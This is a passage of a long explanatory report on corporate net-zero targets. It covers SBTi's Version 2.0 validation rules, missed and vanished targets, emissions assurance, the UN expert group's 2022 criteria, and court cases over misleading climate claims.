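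The validator checks transition plans less strictly than targets. It confirms that a plan exists and contains the required parts, such as planned actions, dates and assumptions. SBTi states that this does not endorse the plan's quality, completeness or feasibility. It leaves that judgement to outsiders, but in most cases they can't read a Category A company's plan until the company publishes it, up to 15 months after validation. A plan that relied on a technology nobody sells could pass if the company listed this among its assumptions.

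SBTi also cautions that a target in line with a net-zero pathway doesn't guarantee that the economy, or even the company's own sector, will reach net zero. Validation shows only that a company's promised cut is at least as large as an accepted formula requires.

With narrow exceptions, companies that extract coal, oil or gas cannot get targets validated. SBTi has no method for them yet and, according to Hans and Mooldijk, will begin to scope one in 2027. It has stopped accepting commitments from the sector and removed those it had already accepted. Companies that earn less than half their revenue from selling or distributing fossil fuels can still apply. The pause is defensible, since a weak rule for oil companies would be worse than none, but it leaves out the companies whose products cause most of the warming.

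### Strong and weak targets under one label

Hans and Mooldijk mainly object that validation may not separate ambitious targets from those that meet only the basic requirements. For example, under the old rules, SBTi gave the fast-fashion company Shein 1.5°C validation for its 2030 and 2050 targets, putting it in the same class as H&M Group. H&M has promised to cut emissions by 56% by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Shein has promised renewable energy only in its own operations, but its value chain produces 95% of its emissions. Hans and Mooldijk estimate that Shein's 2030 target would let it emit more than twice as much as in 2021.

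A validated target can still allow this if the company grew quickly before its base year. A company that tripled its emissions and then met a 25% reduction target would still emit 2.25 times its original amount. Version 2.0's requirement to use the latest base year will not prevent this and may make it more common. Critics chose H&M and Shein to make a point, so the example does not show how often such pairs occur, but the scope 3 menu gives reason to expect more of them. Of two boiler makers with identical factories, one could choose a 19% cut and the other a heat pump share, and a newspaper reader would learn only that SBTi had validated both targets.

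NewClimate Institute (2025) had also told SBTi during the consultation that similar companies might end up with targets that nobody could compare. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* makes the same point about Version 2.0, but NewClimate is one of that project's partners, so the two sources are not fully independent. Hans and Mooldijk also found little evidence on whether supplier and customer targets reduce emissions.

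SBTi has not answered NewClimate directly, but the foreword to Version 2.0 contains a general defence. SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, writes that companies had set targets in good faith and then run into supply chains they could not fully control, technologies not yet available at scale, and investment cycles that did not fit the target period. He argues that a standard that ignored these barriers would help neither the companies nor the transition. SBTi now expects companies to pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis, with an assessment at the end of each five-year cycle.

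Real barriers, such as a furnace with fifteen years of life left, are a reason to offer several kinds of target, but not to give them all the same label. Hans and Mooldijk suggest a higher grade, such as an SBTi "Gold" validation. SBTi already grades companies elsewhere. It offers three levels of recognition to companies that pay for climate action beyond their own targets, and it sets rising thresholds for hourly matching. A similar scale for targets would let a cautious company join without giving it the same grade as a bold one. But it would probably annoy the companies that received the lower grade, and SBTi depends on companies to apply.

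### Fees and independence

SBTi's income comes from core funding, project grants and validation fees, which it says only cover the cost of the service. The companies it judges pay those fees, which creates a conflict of interest that financial auditors also face. SBTi has some protections against this, including public criteria, which limit how lenient a reviewer can be and let outsiders repeat much of the arithmetic. Its *Target Validation Protocol* (2019) already included a conflict of interest policy for reviewers.

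The separation between the charity and its subsidiary offers less protection than it seems to, because the charity owns SBTi Services outright and a drop in applications would hurt both. The subsidiary also treats applicants as customers, and Cochrane reported that satisfaction scores had risen above 80%. Those scores are harder to interpret than they would be for an ordinary customer service, because SBTi Services is supposed to refuse some applicants.

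In July 2026, the subsidiary began selling companies an assessment of how close they are to meeting Version 2.0 (SBTi, 2026). SBTi Services' *Readiness Assessment Service* lists a price of $4,200, or $500 for smaller companies, and the result is not binding. A company can therefore pay the validator to find the gaps in its target and pay it again to judge the corrected one. A reviewer may find it awkward to reject a target that a colleague has just helped to correct, though the arrangement need not corrupt the judgement.

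Industry also has a large say in the criteria. Companies sent 75% of the survey responses in both consultations, while civil society sent 10% in the first and 8% in the second. Between drafts, SBTi softened rules that many companies disliked, such as those on hourly matching. SBTi could reply that it also consulted expert groups with balanced membership, and that it kept mandatory assurance for larger companies despite complaints about the cost. It also has to keep enough companies in the scheme for it to matter. Several of the reasons it gives for weakening rules amount to a fear that companies would otherwise stay away, and nobody knows how many would have.

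### The carbon credit dispute of April 2024

The sharpest dispute over SBTi's independence was between its board and its staff. On 9 April 2024 the board of trustees announced that it intended to let companies count certificates, including carbon credits, against their scope 3 emissions. Supporters argued that companies have little control over those emissions and that credits would pay for cuts elsewhere in the meantime. Many of SBTi's staff wrote to management, calling for the withdrawal of the statement and the resignation of the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees who had supported it. They said the board had bypassed SBTi's technical staff and advisers, and that credits would let companies delay cutting their own emissions.

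The complaint about procedure was serious. Under SBTi's rules for developing standards, the board formally adopts a standard, and may reject one or send it back to the Technical Department and Technical Council. In April the board announced the result before those two bodies had done their work. Three days later it said that it had not changed any standard and that any change would go through the usual process. In July Amaral announced that he would leave, citing personal reasons. Later that month SBTi published a review of the evidence it had received on carbon credits. The evidence suggested that various kinds of credits had failed to deliver the cuts they were supposed to represent.

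Version 2.0 settles most of the dispute in the staff's favour. Companies still cannot count carbon credits towards their targets. Rajah & Tann Asia's *SBTi Net-Zero Standard V2.0*, a law firm's briefing, explains that companies can earn recognition in the voluntary scheme by using verified credits to cover some of the emissions they have yet to eliminate. The lowest level requires them to cover only 1%. From 2035, Category A companies will also have to support carbon removals equal to at least 1% of their emissions.

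Those who wanted more flexibility did get some. A company that cannot cut emissions at the source can now support its target with certificates for products such as low-carbon steel or biomethane, even if the steel went to another factory. It must report the certificates separately from its physical inventory and may claim only to have contributed to a wider change. Hans and Mooldijk point out that SBTi's 2025 review of certificates found little consensus on whether they can support claims about reduced emissions. SBTi has not yet worked out how it will count projects outside a company's physical inventory when it assesses progress at the end of a target's term.

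## What happens when a target falls due

More than a thousand companies had a climate target that ended in 2020. Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and two co-authors set out to learn what became of those targets, and *Nature Climate Change* published their study in January 2025. They used the emissions and target data that 1,041 companies had given to CDP before 2020, and then looked for the outcome that each company reported. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes the results:

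| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported that it met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Company reported that it missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Target "disappeared" | 320 | 31% |

A target counted as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it or moved it to a later year. Lu said the authors' agreement with CDP bars them from naming these companies, but Columbia News Service gives Finnair as an example. In 2017 the airline promised to cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention the promise, and by then it had new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

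Among the companies that reported an outcome, only about 12% had missed their target. In a check of 117 of the companies whose targets had disappeared, all of which had promised to cut their total emissions, 63% would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies with vanished targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, would have missed. This estimate is rough because the 203 unchecked companies may differ. The other 43 companies in the check would have met their targets but still stopped reporting on them, so embarrassment cannot be the only explanation. A company may also drop a target because it has merged, or because a new sustainability director prefers a different one.

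Even the 61% probably overstates the success rate in ordinary years. The pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft in 2020, which helped many companies meet targets for total emissions. The figures also came from the companies themselves, and the study counted any target a company met as a success, however easy it was.

Few people noticed the failures. A search of two business news databases for the 88 companies that had admitted missing their targets found coverage of only three. A keyword search can miss articles, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the picture. Investors also had little reason to react. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that investors want reliable profit forecasts because they judge companies against them, but have no comparable demand for emissions forecasts. He thinks a carbon price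 would change this, because companies that had not cut their emissions would have to pay for them. NewClimate Institute's op-ed *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account*, which cites the 2020 study, complains that companies win recognition for announcing ambitious targets but face weak scrutiny over delivering them.

### Whether targets change emissions

Many companies whose targets are not yet due have made little progress. According to *Emission Impossible*, a report by the American business research group The Conference Board, about 58% of S&P 500 companies with a scope 1 target have reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions since 2021. For companies with a scope 3 target, the figure is 62%. Some of these companies may still succeed, since a factory's emissions can stay flat until it replaces its only furnace in 2029. But only 24% of the sustainability executives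 the group polled were confident in their targets across most scopes.

According to the same report, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, against 34% of the Russell 3000, a broader index that includes many smaller companies. Between 2021 and 2025, median scope 1 emissions were flat among the S&P 500 and fell by 41% across the Russell 3000. This doesn't show that companies do better without targets, because the median can fall just because smaller companies start to report. If three companies report 10, 50 and 90 tonnes, the median is 50. If two small ones then join them with 5 and 8 tonnes, the median drops to 10, although no company has cut its emissions.

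To find out whether validation affects emissions, researchers have to compare companies that have validated targets with similar companies that don't, before and after validation. Suppose validated companies cut their emissions by 4% a year and the others by 2%. If the same companies had been cutting by 3% and 1% before any of them applied to SBTi, the two-point gap was there before validation. Companies that expect to cut their emissions anyway have the most reason to seek validation, a problem economists call self-selection. Comparing trends removes only part of this problem, because a new chief executive might order a cleaner furnace and apply to SBTi in the same month.

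The choice of emissions data also affects the answer. Companies can report scope 2 emissions based on the average pollution of the local grid (the location-based method) or on the electricity contracts and certificates they have bought (the market-based method). The Conference Board found that the S&P 500's median scope 2 emissions fell by about 39% between 2021 and 2025 under the location-based method and 59% under the market-based method. A researcher who used market-based figures might therefore credit targets with a large effect that came mostly from buying certificates. Targets could also seem less effective than they are, because companies preparing for validation often count more carefully and find emissions they had left out, which makes their totals seem to rise.

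The Conference Board's figures cannot show whether validation lowers emissions, because none of them compares validated companies with similar ones that have no validated target. The same is true of an often-quoted 2025 estimate from the consultancy Accenture that 16% of the world's largest companies are on track for net zero by 2050. *Climate standards setter unveils more lenient rules for companies* (McIntyre, 2026) cites that estimate as background to SBTi's new rules.

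### How an outside firm checks the tonnes

Companies count their own emissions, and many pay an accountant or engineering firm to check the count. The firm and the company first agree on which sites, scopes and year the check will cover and which accounting rules apply, usually the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's. The firm also decides how large an error would have to be to matter, often around 5% of the total.

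Scope 1 is easier to check. The boiler maker reported 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from burning gas in 2026. A cubic metre of natural gas releases about 2 kilograms, so its gas bills should add up to about 30 million cubic metres. An auditor who finds bills for 36 million knows something is wrong.

No gas bills exist to support the 5 million tonnes that the company reported for its customers' boilers, because most of that gas has yet to be burned. The figure depends on how long the company assumes a boiler lasts. Assuming fifteen years instead of twenty would cut the total to 3.75 million tonnes, a difference of fourteen times the factories' annual emissions. An auditor can check that the company has stated its assumption and has some evidence for it, and can redo the multiplication, but cannot know when people will replace their boilers.

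A company could thus appear to meet a target by changing its method. To prevent this, SBTi (2026) requires companies to check at the end of a target's term whether new methods, better data or corrected errors would change the base-year emissions of any scope by 5% or more. If so, the company must recalculate the base year, and a large company must have the new figure assured. Smaller changes can still help a company meet its target. If a new method lowered the boiler maker's measured gas emissions by 4%, the company could meet its 19% target for them with a real cut of about 15%.

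Under Version 2.0 of SBTi's standard, Category A companies must get at least limited assurance of their base-year inventory and of the data and calculations behind their final progress report. For the base year, they must also publish the level of assurance, the emissions the check left out, and a summary of the auditor's findings. In the first draft of 2025, SBTi's *Draft standard chapter 5 assessing and communicating progress* still left open whether companies should be required or only encouraged to get outside assurance of their progress data.

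A clean assurance report doesn't show whether the target was enough, because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol sets no limit on how many tonnes a company may emit. A company that misses its target by a wide margin can get the same clean report as one that meets it, as long as it reports the miss correctly. Even when the auditor checks the progress calculation at the end of the term, the conclusion covers only how much of the promised cut the company made.

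### The new five-year cycle

Until Version 2.0, SBTi did not check whether companies had met their targets. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that validators examined a target when the company set it and again every five years. According to ESG Post's *SBTi issues guidance for mandatory five-year climate target reviews*, the five-year review tested whether the target was still robust and in line with current science, not whether the company had made progress. A company could therefore pass while its emissions rose. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the new cycle replaces this review.

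Each year of the cycle, the company must publish its scope 1 and 2 emissions, its progress against each target and the actions it has taken, along with any serious barriers and its plans to deal with them. It must also state whether anyone has assured the figures. SBTi recommends a full scope 3 inventory every year but does not require one. If the boiler maker had chosen a target for the share of heat pumps in its sales, it would report that share annually, but readers might have to wait until the end of the cycle to see the emissions from its gas boilers, which account for 98% of its total emissions.

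When the target's term ends, the company draws up a full inventory of its emissions in all three scopes and calculates how much each has changed since the base year. It also has to explain what hindered its progress. An SBTi-recognized validation body then checks this report against the criteria and must finish within 12 months of the end of the term.

For a target that ends in December 2031, the assessment must be complete by December 2032. The company then publishes the details in its next round of reporting, and SBTi's dashboard must show the outcome within six months, so the public entry might not appear until the middle of 2033. An attentive reader of the company's annual reports could have spotted a miss earlier. The company can submit its next target from two years before the old one ends to a year after. If it submits in early 2030, it does so almost two years before anyone can tell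 whether it has met the old target.

SBTi plans to set minimum progress criteria that companies must meet before they can renew their targets after their first cycle. In late October 2026, SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026), part of the online edition of Version 2.0, still said the criteria "will be set out" in an Assurance Manual. Companies will begin setting targets under the new rules in 2027, mostly for five years, so SBTi has time to write the criteria, but the first applicants will sign up without knowing how much progress they will need to make.

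SBTi has already made some other consequences definite. A company must correct any material breach of the criteria found in an earlier assessment, such as missing assurance, before it can get its next target approved. SBTi also offers optional recognition to companies that pay for climate action beyond their own targets. To be recognized again in a later cycle, a company must have made substantial progress, in line with the expected path for each target, but SBTi has not yet written a test of progress for staying in the scheme.

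### What a missed target adds

SBTi expects a company that misses its target to catch up, because its next target will be steeper. If the 100,000-tonne company from the section on carbon budgets makes no cut before 2030, its new line to 10,000 tonnes in 2050 falls by 4,500 tonnes a year instead of 3,600. The new line reaches 77,500 tonnes in 2035, compared with 64,000 on the old one.

The company now has to cut 25% faster, but by 2050 it will still have emitted 225,000 tonnes, or 16%, more than it first planned. Only 45,000 tonnes of the excess come from the five years when the company does nothing. The other 180,000 come after 2030, when the company follows its new path exactly and its annual reports show it on target.

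With a recent base year, the calculation leaves out both the earlier excess and the fact that the company should be starting from a lower level. If the company misses again and again, each new target looks bolder than the last:

| Company makes no cut until | Promised cut over the next five years | Total emissions, 2025 to 2050 (tonnes) | Excess over the original line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts cutting in 2025 | 18% | 1,375,000 | None |
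| 2030 | 22.5% | 1,600,000 | 16% |
| 2035 | 30% | 1,825,000 | 33% |
| 2040 | 45% | 2,050,000 | 49% |
| 2045 | 90% | 2,275,000 | 65% |

A reader comparing companies' new targets could not easily tell which companies had missed their old ones. The company that kept its first promise would enter 2030 at 82,000 tonnes and have to cut another 18,000 by 2035, which is 22% of its new base-year emissions. The company that did nothing would promise nearly the same percentage, 22.5%, but would be allowed to emit 13,500 tonnes more in 2035.

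The new base year, which SBTi describes as "a continuation, not a reset", reflects the company as it is now, after any sales and mergers. Requiring a recent year stops a company from picking one with unusually high emissions to make its cuts look large. It also means that successful companies have to keep cutting. One that had already reached 64,000 tonnes in 2030 would have nothing to do until 2035 under the original line, but from a new base year it must cut to 50,500 tonnes by then. The rule is therefore stricter for the company that did well than for the one that did nothing, which is allowed 77,500 tonnes in 2035.

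Companies could keep the recent base year and still make up the excess. The company that did nothing could do so by 2050 if it cut its annual emissions by 6,000 tonnes each year from 2030 until they reached 10,000 tonnes. To make up all of the excess by 2035, it would have to cut its emissions to 28,000 tonnes in that year, which few factories could manage. SBTi dropped the budget method, which would have carried past emissions forward. It recommends that companies that miss their targets buy carbon removals, but it does not count these as progress. If SBTi made the purchase compulsory at $80 a tonne, the price it uses for its highest level of recognition, the company would pay $3.6 million for the first 45,000 tonnes.

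### Best efforts

Under SBTi's best-efforts rule, a company that misses its target can set a new one and stay in the scheme if it shows that it used the means within its control and took credible action to address the barriers. Suppose the boiler maker orders an electric furnace for 2029 and applies for a larger grid connection in good time, but then learns that the grid operator cannot provide one until 2033, so it will miss its target. Removing it from the dashboard would punish it for the operator's delay without speeding up the connection.

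Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports another argument for the rule, that it should encourage ambitious targets over cautious ones. If a company lost its validation for missing a target, its board would promise only what it was sure to achieve. That is true of companies that choose their own percentages, but SBTi's formulas set a minimum, so a cautious board cannot promise less than that and still get validated. It can stay out of the scheme or pick one of the looser scope 3 options. The best-efforts rule may bring more companies into the scheme, but it's harder to see why it would raise the targets of those that would have joined anyway.

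The 2020 study offers a better argument for leniency. Companies whose targets disappeared avoided reporting a result, and harsher penalties for admitting failure could tempt more companies to do the same. SBTi now requires every company to report at the end of the cycle and explain any shortfall, which is useful even if no company is expelled. But the study is also evidence against relying on leniency. Hardly any of the companies that admitted failure appeared in the press, so admitting it brought them little bad publicity, yet 320 others still let their targets vanish.

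Critics object that almost any company can say it did its best. reddmonitor, in *The Science Based Targets initiatives caves in to corporate lobbying*, calls the clause a loophole for this reason. Jessica Nicol of Zero Carbon Analytics, quoted by OneStop ESG, counts it among several "pretty big loopholes" in the new rules. The criteria give this worry some basis. Companies must take direct action where it is feasible before they turn to certificates and other indirect measures, but SBTi defines "feasible" partly by the norms of the company's sector, so a company can be late and still meet the norm if its whole industry is late.

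SBTi does not accept a company's own preferences or cost alone as a "structural constraint" that justifies turning to action elsewhere in its sector. But cost is the reason companies are most likely to give. In a Conference Board poll, 55% of executives named capital allocation, cost or return on investment as a likely reason for adjusting or delaying a target. SBTi has not said whether validators judging best efforts should always reject that reason. If validators do reject it, a large share of companies may fail, and if they don't, the best-efforts test will exclude very few.

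Version 2.0 is stricter about missed targets than the rules it replaces, because under the old five-year review a company that missed its target faced no assessment of its progress. The headline on McIntyre's report that companies could now miss their targets and remain compliant called the new rules "more lenient". They are more lenient than a strict pass mark, but SBTi never had one. Trellis' *The SBTi net-zero update is falling short*, a commentary written while SBTi was still drafting, asked for "realism when targets are missed" and compulsory interim targets for removals. SBTi adopted the realism, but from 2035 its removal requirement will be the same size whether or not a company met its target.

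Much now depends on the minimum progress criteria. Suppose SBTi required companies to deliver at least half of the promised cut before they could renew. The 100,000-tonne company would have to cut its emissions to 91,000 tonnes by 2030, and its excess by 2050 would be at most 112,500 tonnes if it kept to its next line. SBTi would need an exception for cases like the late grid connection, and it would have to turn away some paying customers. Those companies could set their own targets or have none.

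## The UN expert group's 2022 criteria for net-zero pledges

A company that SBTi turns away, or that never applies, can still announce a net-zero target. By early 2022 thousands of companies, investors, cities and regions had done so, but they did not all mean the same thing by "net zero". In March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-Level Expert Group to write common criteria. According to its terms of reference, the lack of accepted standards left room for greenwashing, meaning misleading claims about environmental performance or intentions, and could discredit companies that were serious. Higham (2022), writing for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, adds that fossil fuel lobbyists had outnumbered any single delegation at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow a few months earlier.

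Guterres chose 17 people, with Canada's former environment minister Catherine McKenna as chair. They included Zhou Xiaochuan, who had run China's central bank for 15 years; Mary Nichols, a former head of California's air pollution regulator; a Greenpeace veteran; and the chief executive of a Colombian coffee company. Another member, Günther Thallinger, sat on the board of the insurer Allianz and chaired the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, one of the bodies whose rules the group would judge. Members served in a personal capacity.

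The UN High-Level Expert Group met monthly, held 43 regional and thematic consultations and received 296 written submissions. It published *Integrity Matters* at COP27 in Egypt in November 2022, and cautioned that not every member agreed with every recommendation.

### What the ten recommendations test

The group arranged its recommendations roughly in the order in which a company would meet them, from announcing a pledge to living under regulation. Sorted by what they test, they look like this:

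| Recommendation | Main demand | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pledge | Leaders make it publicly, with targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035 | Mainly adequacy |
| 2. Targets | Cuts in total emissions across scopes 1, 2 and 3, in line with 1.5°C | Adequacy |
| 3. Credits | None count towards interim targets | Adequacy |
| 4. Transition plan | A public plan, updated every five years, with yearly progress reports | Whether the target is achievable, and adherence |
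| 5. Fossil fuels | No new supply, and dates for closing coal plants | Conduct outside the target |
| 6. Lobbying | No lobbying against climate policy | Conduct outside the target |
| 7. People and nature | No deforestation in operations or supply chains after 2025 | Mostly conduct outside the target |
| 8. Transparency | Yearly public data, with emissions cuts verified by independent third parties | Adherence |
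| 9. Finance | More investment in developing countries' energy transitions | Conduct outside the target |
| 10. Regulation | Binding rules, starting with the largest corporate emitters | Governments' conduct |

To pass the adequacy test, targets must be consistent with pathways on which global emissions fall to at least 50% below their 2020 level by 2030. If the boiler maker's factories emitted 85,000 tonnes in 2020, halving that would leave 42,500 tonnes. Under Version 2.0 of SBTi's standard, the same factories would start from 88,000 tonnes in 2026 and could still emit 74,800 in 2030. The group names SBTi among the bodies that could check a company's method, so the boiler maker could have SBTi's approval and still be far from halving its emissions. The group could not have foreseen this, since SBTi published Version 2.0 almost four years later.

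A pledge must also represent a "fair share" of the global effort. The group wants companies that can cut faster than 50% to do so, and accepts that some in developing countries will need more support, but it gives no formula. Higham points out that someone still has to decide how much each sector, and each company within it, must cut and by when. This is again the problem of dividing the carbon budget, which the group's 17 experts did not solve in their seven months of work.

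The group strongly encouraged companies that are meeting their interim targets to buy high-quality carbon credits for their remaining emissions, as an extra contribution, but said they can never use credits to replace emissions cuts.

The group also set conditions for calling a company "net zero aligned" and for saying it has achieved net zero. A company is aligned if a third party has checked its method, its pledge and reports cover the whole value chain, and it is "achieving or exceeding its interim targets" according to independently verified reports. It has achieved net zero when it reaches its long-term target and neutralises its remaining emissions with permanent removals. The conditions for alignment are stricter than SBTi's best-efforts rule. If the boiler maker missed its target because the grid operator was four years late with a connection, it could stay in SBTi's scheme but would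 no longer be aligned under the group's definition.

The transition plan has to show how the company's investment matches its targets, how executives' pay depends on them and which public policies the company is relying on. The company must also explain any changes to the plan each year. If that rule had existed and companies had followed it, they would have had to explain why 320 targets disappeared around 2020.

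To check whether pledges were being kept, the group wanted comparable yearly data in an open format, feeding into a UN portal. It noted that no international system existed for verifying net-zero pledges, and asked for a review of whether two existing assurance standards were suitable. It also told alliances and other voluntary schemes to publish a process for removing members who break their commitments, to accept complaints from the public and to avoid conflicts of interest.

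Recommendation 5 covers what a company builds and finances, regardless of its reported emissions. Coal power plants should close by 2030 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and by 2040 elsewhere. Banks should immediately stop lending to companies that plan new coal mines or plants. Oil and gas exploration and production should also end, though the group set no date for ending production. An emissions target alone can miss these activities. For example, a bank could cut the emissions attributed to its portfolio by selling its stake in a coal mine to a buyer who runs the mine for longer. The group warned against passing fossil fuel assets to new owners.

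The recommendation on finance is the hardest to turn into a test. The group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that developing economies will need $1 trillion a year for the energy transition by the end of the decade, and notes that capital there can cost up to seven times as much as in rich countries. It asks multinationals and financial institutions to "consistently take more risk", but an auditor could not determine whether a particular bank had taken enough.

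### Lobbying as a criterion

Suppose a government proposes to end sales of new gas boilers in 2035, and a boiler maker's trade association successfully campaigns to delay the date to 2040. An SBTi validator would still find that the company's target matched the formula, and an auditor would still confirm its emissions figures, because neither has any reason to look at who paid for the campaign.

If sales continue at their present rate, the boilers the company sells in those five extra years would emit 25 million tonnes over their lives, though the heat pumps that customers might have bought instead would also cause some emissions. A scope 3 target could cover part of this. But competitors' boilers also stay on the market for five more years, and even an honest inventory of the company's emissions would not include theirs. Lobbying can help or harm the climate more than anything in a company's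 own accounts.

Under recommendation 6, the boiler maker would have to publish its trade association memberships, press the association to change its position, and plan what to do if the association refused, including the option of leaving. It would also have to name the policies it needs to cut emissions in line with 1.5°C and estimate the cuts they would make possible. That list would help anyone judging a missed target, because a company that blames a slow grid operator looks more believable if it had spent the previous five years asking for faster connections.

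A company's lobbying is harder to grade than its emissions. A company may oppose a carbon tax because it thinks a product standard would work better, and an assessor who calls this obstruction is partly judging a choice of policy. Much lobbying also happens in private. Still, some cases are clear, and outsiders already grade companies on them. In 2024 Guterres asked McKenna to review progress. The resulting report from the UN High-Level Expert Group, *Integrity Matters: The Hard Work is Now* (2024), uses scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate. Of the more than 500 companies InfluenceMap assessed, fewer than 10% lobbied fully in line with the Paris Agreement, and about one in four worked against it.

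InfluenceMap also counted 41 leaders among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, up from 27 a year earlier, though even leading companies struggled to bring their trade associations into line. Where G20 countries regulate climate lobbying at all, they mostly require companies to disclose it, but not to make it match their transition plans.

### Uptake by November 2024

By the time of the review, 1,145 of the 2,000 largest listed companies had a net-zero target, up from 929 in 2023. But at most 5% of the 2,000 met all the basic criteria, which is at most about one in eleven of those with a target. Targets usually fell short in substance, for example by counting only carbon dioxide or leaving out scope 3 emissions.

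Other counts in the review were just as low:

- Almost one in three companies with a net-zero target had not published a plan for meeting it.
- One in twenty ruled out using carbon credits to meet it.
- Among companies that told CDP they had a transition plan, 2% reported on all 21 of the indicators that CDP uses to judge such plans.
- Some 3% of companies that produce oil or gas had pledged to phase out production completely.
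- Three-quarters of more than 700 financial institutions with net-zero commitments had no public policy on deforestation.

Nearly all of these figures come from reading what companies have published, so they are better evidence of the targets' adequacy than of companies' adherence to them. The review had less evidence on adherence. Climate Action 100+, an investor group that follows 168 of the heaviest emitters, found that most had cut their emissions per unit of output over three years, but fewer were cutting emissions fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C.

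Other bodies have written some of the group's demands into their rules. C40, a network of large cities, made an updated climate planning framework compulsory for its members. CDP's 21 indicators largely match the group's criteria. The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance decided that members would not count credits towards their targets before 2030. ISO began turning its net-zero guidelines into a standard that outsiders can verify compliance with. Reporting to the UN portal has also grown. The *COP30 Action Agenda Outcomes Report* (2025), from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), counts 189 initiatives that reported their progress in 2025, six times as many as the year before.

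It is hard to tell how much of this the group caused. It built its criteria on existing schemes, including SBTi's, so they shared some features from the start. Thallinger helped to write the criteria while he chaired the asset owners' alliance, and the evidence on uptake comes mainly from a review by the group's own chair. The group's influence should be easiest to see in the demands that went furthest beyond existing standards, such as those on lobbying and fossil fuel production, but companies had done the least to meet those.

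### A text that nobody had to follow

The group could not enforce its criteria. Guterres told voluntary schemes to bring their rules into line with them by COP28, at the end of 2023. The United Nations' *Implementing the recommendations of the High-level Expert Group’s report* offers a checklist that companies can use to record how well they match the criteria, but companies fill it in themselves and face no penalty for leaving it blank. The group wrote in 2022 that voluntary commitments "can only take us so far", and McKenna concluded two years later that they were not sufficient.

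That was the reason for recommendation 10. One member, the Spanish financial regulator Helena Viñes Fiestas, told IPE, a magazine for pension investors, that nearly all sustainable finance rules so far had concerned disclosure, and that regulators needed to start changing how companies behave. The Taskforce on Net Zero Policy, which she chaired, began work in December 2023. It examined more than 1,000 policies and found that every G20 member had some that supported the transition of companies, investors, cities or regions, and that the number of such policies had tripled since 2020. Only the European Union required companies to both adopt and publish transition plans compatible with the Paris Agreement, and it has since cut that requirement back.

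Fossil fuel lobbying had intensified by 2025 and was affecting policy, according to an account of the taskforce's latest findings by David Atkin, head of the investor network PRI. Governments have also reversed some of their own climate policies. In her foreword to the 2022 criteria, McKenna praised Canada's carbon price, which large companies had publicly supported, as an example of business and government encouraging each other to act. Mark Carney scrapped the consumer part of it in March 2025, on his first day as prime minister, according to CityNews' *Canada presenting itself as climate leader at COP31, despite policy rollbacks* (2026).

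Supporters reply that the text was never meant to be binding. At COP28 Guterres called it a "blueprint", which standard-setters, regulators and investors can use without anyone's permission. BNP Asset Management and the New York City Comptroller's office, for instance, based a guide for ambitious investors on the recommendations. The supporters have a point, because before 2022 a critic who said a pledge was too weak had to choose among competing standards, and now there is a UN text to quote. But companies can ignore that text, so the reply is strongest where a body with some power over its members, such as C40, has made a criterion compulsory.

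According to the United Nations' *Updates from the Expert Group*, Guterres asked for transition plans aligned with the recommendations by COP30 in 2025, and he repeated the call for implementation at Davos that January. In its third and final report, the group called the next ten years a "decade of delivery" and ended with six calls to action, according to *Integrity Matters: Winning the Future*, a summary on the website of McKenna's consultancy, Climate and Nature Solutions.

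The adequacy test is now outdated. It relies on pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited overshoot", which the group took to mean less than 0.1°C. The World Resources Institute (WRI 2025) reported that negotiators at COP30 acknowledged for the first time in a formal decision that the world was likely to exceed 1.5°C. According to CityNews, a UN report in October 2026 said that emissions had not fallen fast enough for the goal to be possible. The 2022 text has no fallback pathway, so a validator who applied it literally would compare companies with a halving of global emissions by 2030 that is not going to happen. A looser pathway would be easier to defend as a forecast, but it would excuse companies from cuts that they and everyone else failed to make. Recommendation 6 has the same problem because it measures a company's lobbying against the same halving. But a company can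 still publish its trade association memberships, report its emissions every year and have an independent body verify its cuts, since none of these steps depends on a temperature limit.

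## Court rulings and consumer law on misleading climate claims

Consumer law and court orders bind companies, unlike the UN group's criteria, so campaign groups have taken companies to court over their climate promises. Four of these cases raise two separate legal questions. The claimants against the airline KLM and the energy companies TotalEnergies and Santos argued that the company had misled customers or investors. A company that loses such a case can keep its target but must change how it describes the target. In the fourth case, the environmental group Milieudefensie asked Dutch judges to make Shell cut its emissions faster, regardless of what Shell had said in public.

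| Case | What the claimants attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fossielvrij v KLM, Amsterdam, March 2024 | 19 adverts about greener flying | 15 were misleading; no ban and no correction |
| Greenpeace France and others v TotalEnergies, Paris, October 2025 | 44 communications, some about carbon neutrality by 2050 | 3 were misleading; one statement had to come down |
| ACCR v Santos, Australia, February 2026 | A "clear and credible" plan for net zero by 2040, and claims about clean gas and hydrogen | All claims dismissed; the claimant has appealed |
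| Milieudefensie v Shell, The Hague, November 2024 | The size of Shell's emissions cuts | A duty to cut, but no percentage; Milieudefensie went to the Supreme Court |

### How a promise can mislead

A promise about 2040 is neither true nor false in 2020, so Australian judges look at what it implies about the present. They reason that anyone who makes a prediction also implies that they believe it and have reasonable grounds for it. Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it. The speaker has to produce evidence of those grounds, since an outsider could hardly prove that none existed. The judge asks whether what the company knew on the day it made the statement would have persuaded a reasonable person.

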